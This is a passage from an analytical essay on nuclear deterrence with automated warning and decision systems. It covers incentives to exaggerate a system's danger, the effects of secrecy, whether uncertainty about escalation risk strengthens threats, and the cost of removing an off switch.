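A state would have the greatest advantage if its system were safe but its rival thought the system was dangerous, because the rival reacts to the risk it perceives, while the chance of war depends on the actual risk. This gives the state a reason to overstate the danger, perhaps by hinting that its generals no longer fully control the system. The rival will know this and should discount the hints, but it may not discount them completely. It could then put its own forces on higher alert, which would make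 a real accident more likely.

Exaggerating the risk also does harm over time. In the experiments with the British public, explicit nuclear threats increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, although automation didn't add significantly to either effect. And if a state spends years telling the world its warning system is unreliable, others are unlikely to believe it when it says an alarm was false.

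Secrecy makes these incentives hard to check from outside. If a government publishes no test results, outsiders cannot tell whether it has bad results, good results or none.

### Does not knowing make the threat stronger?

Some would say that the operator's ignorance is an advantage, because a rival that can't calculate the risk will avoid it. The break-even figures partly support this. A rival that knew the risk of holding out was 0.01% would hold out. If it instead thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 1%, as the operator's analysts did, and a 90% chance that it is 0.01%, the average risk is 0.109% and the rival gives in, provided that giving in removes the danger.

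The MPs' answers may be an example. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that some therefore preferred to back down. This is a plausible explanation of why they became more cautious even though they didn't think a strike was more likely. But the study didn't measure how sure the MPs were. Schwartz and Horowitz offer another explanation, that an unprecedented machine gives a politician a better excuse for backing down.

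Seibt (2026) argues that a threat that leaves something to chance might keep deterrence working in Taiwan even as America's ability and desire to defend the island come into doubt. Seibt warns that this is precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions. The Arms Control Association is more pessimistic and argues that reckless use of AI would add new uncertainties to a practice that is already unsustainable.

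The argument that ignorance helps has a weakness whoever the rival is, because an average risk of 0.109% is above both the rival's limit and the operator's. If they have the same stakes and information, a risk that ought to make the rival give in ought also to make the operator withdraw the threat. Uncertainty helps the operator only if it knows more than the rival, cares more about the dispute or has leaders who mind the danger less. Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that chance becomes leverage through personal differences in tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. A government that doesn't know its own system's escalation probability has given up the advantage of knowing more and has to hope for one of the others.

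A state could try to win by making the system impossible to stop. Schelling observes that a more automatic device may be less risky, because the rival has less reason to prolong the danger by testing whether the other side will give way. This makes sense for his black box, because everybody knows the odds. But a state that did this with an untested decision system would be committing itself to odds it doesn't know. The rival can hold out if there is an off switch, waiting for someone to use it. If the state removes the switch and then learns during the crisis that the risk is 1% rather than 0.01%, it can only hope the rival gives in quickly.
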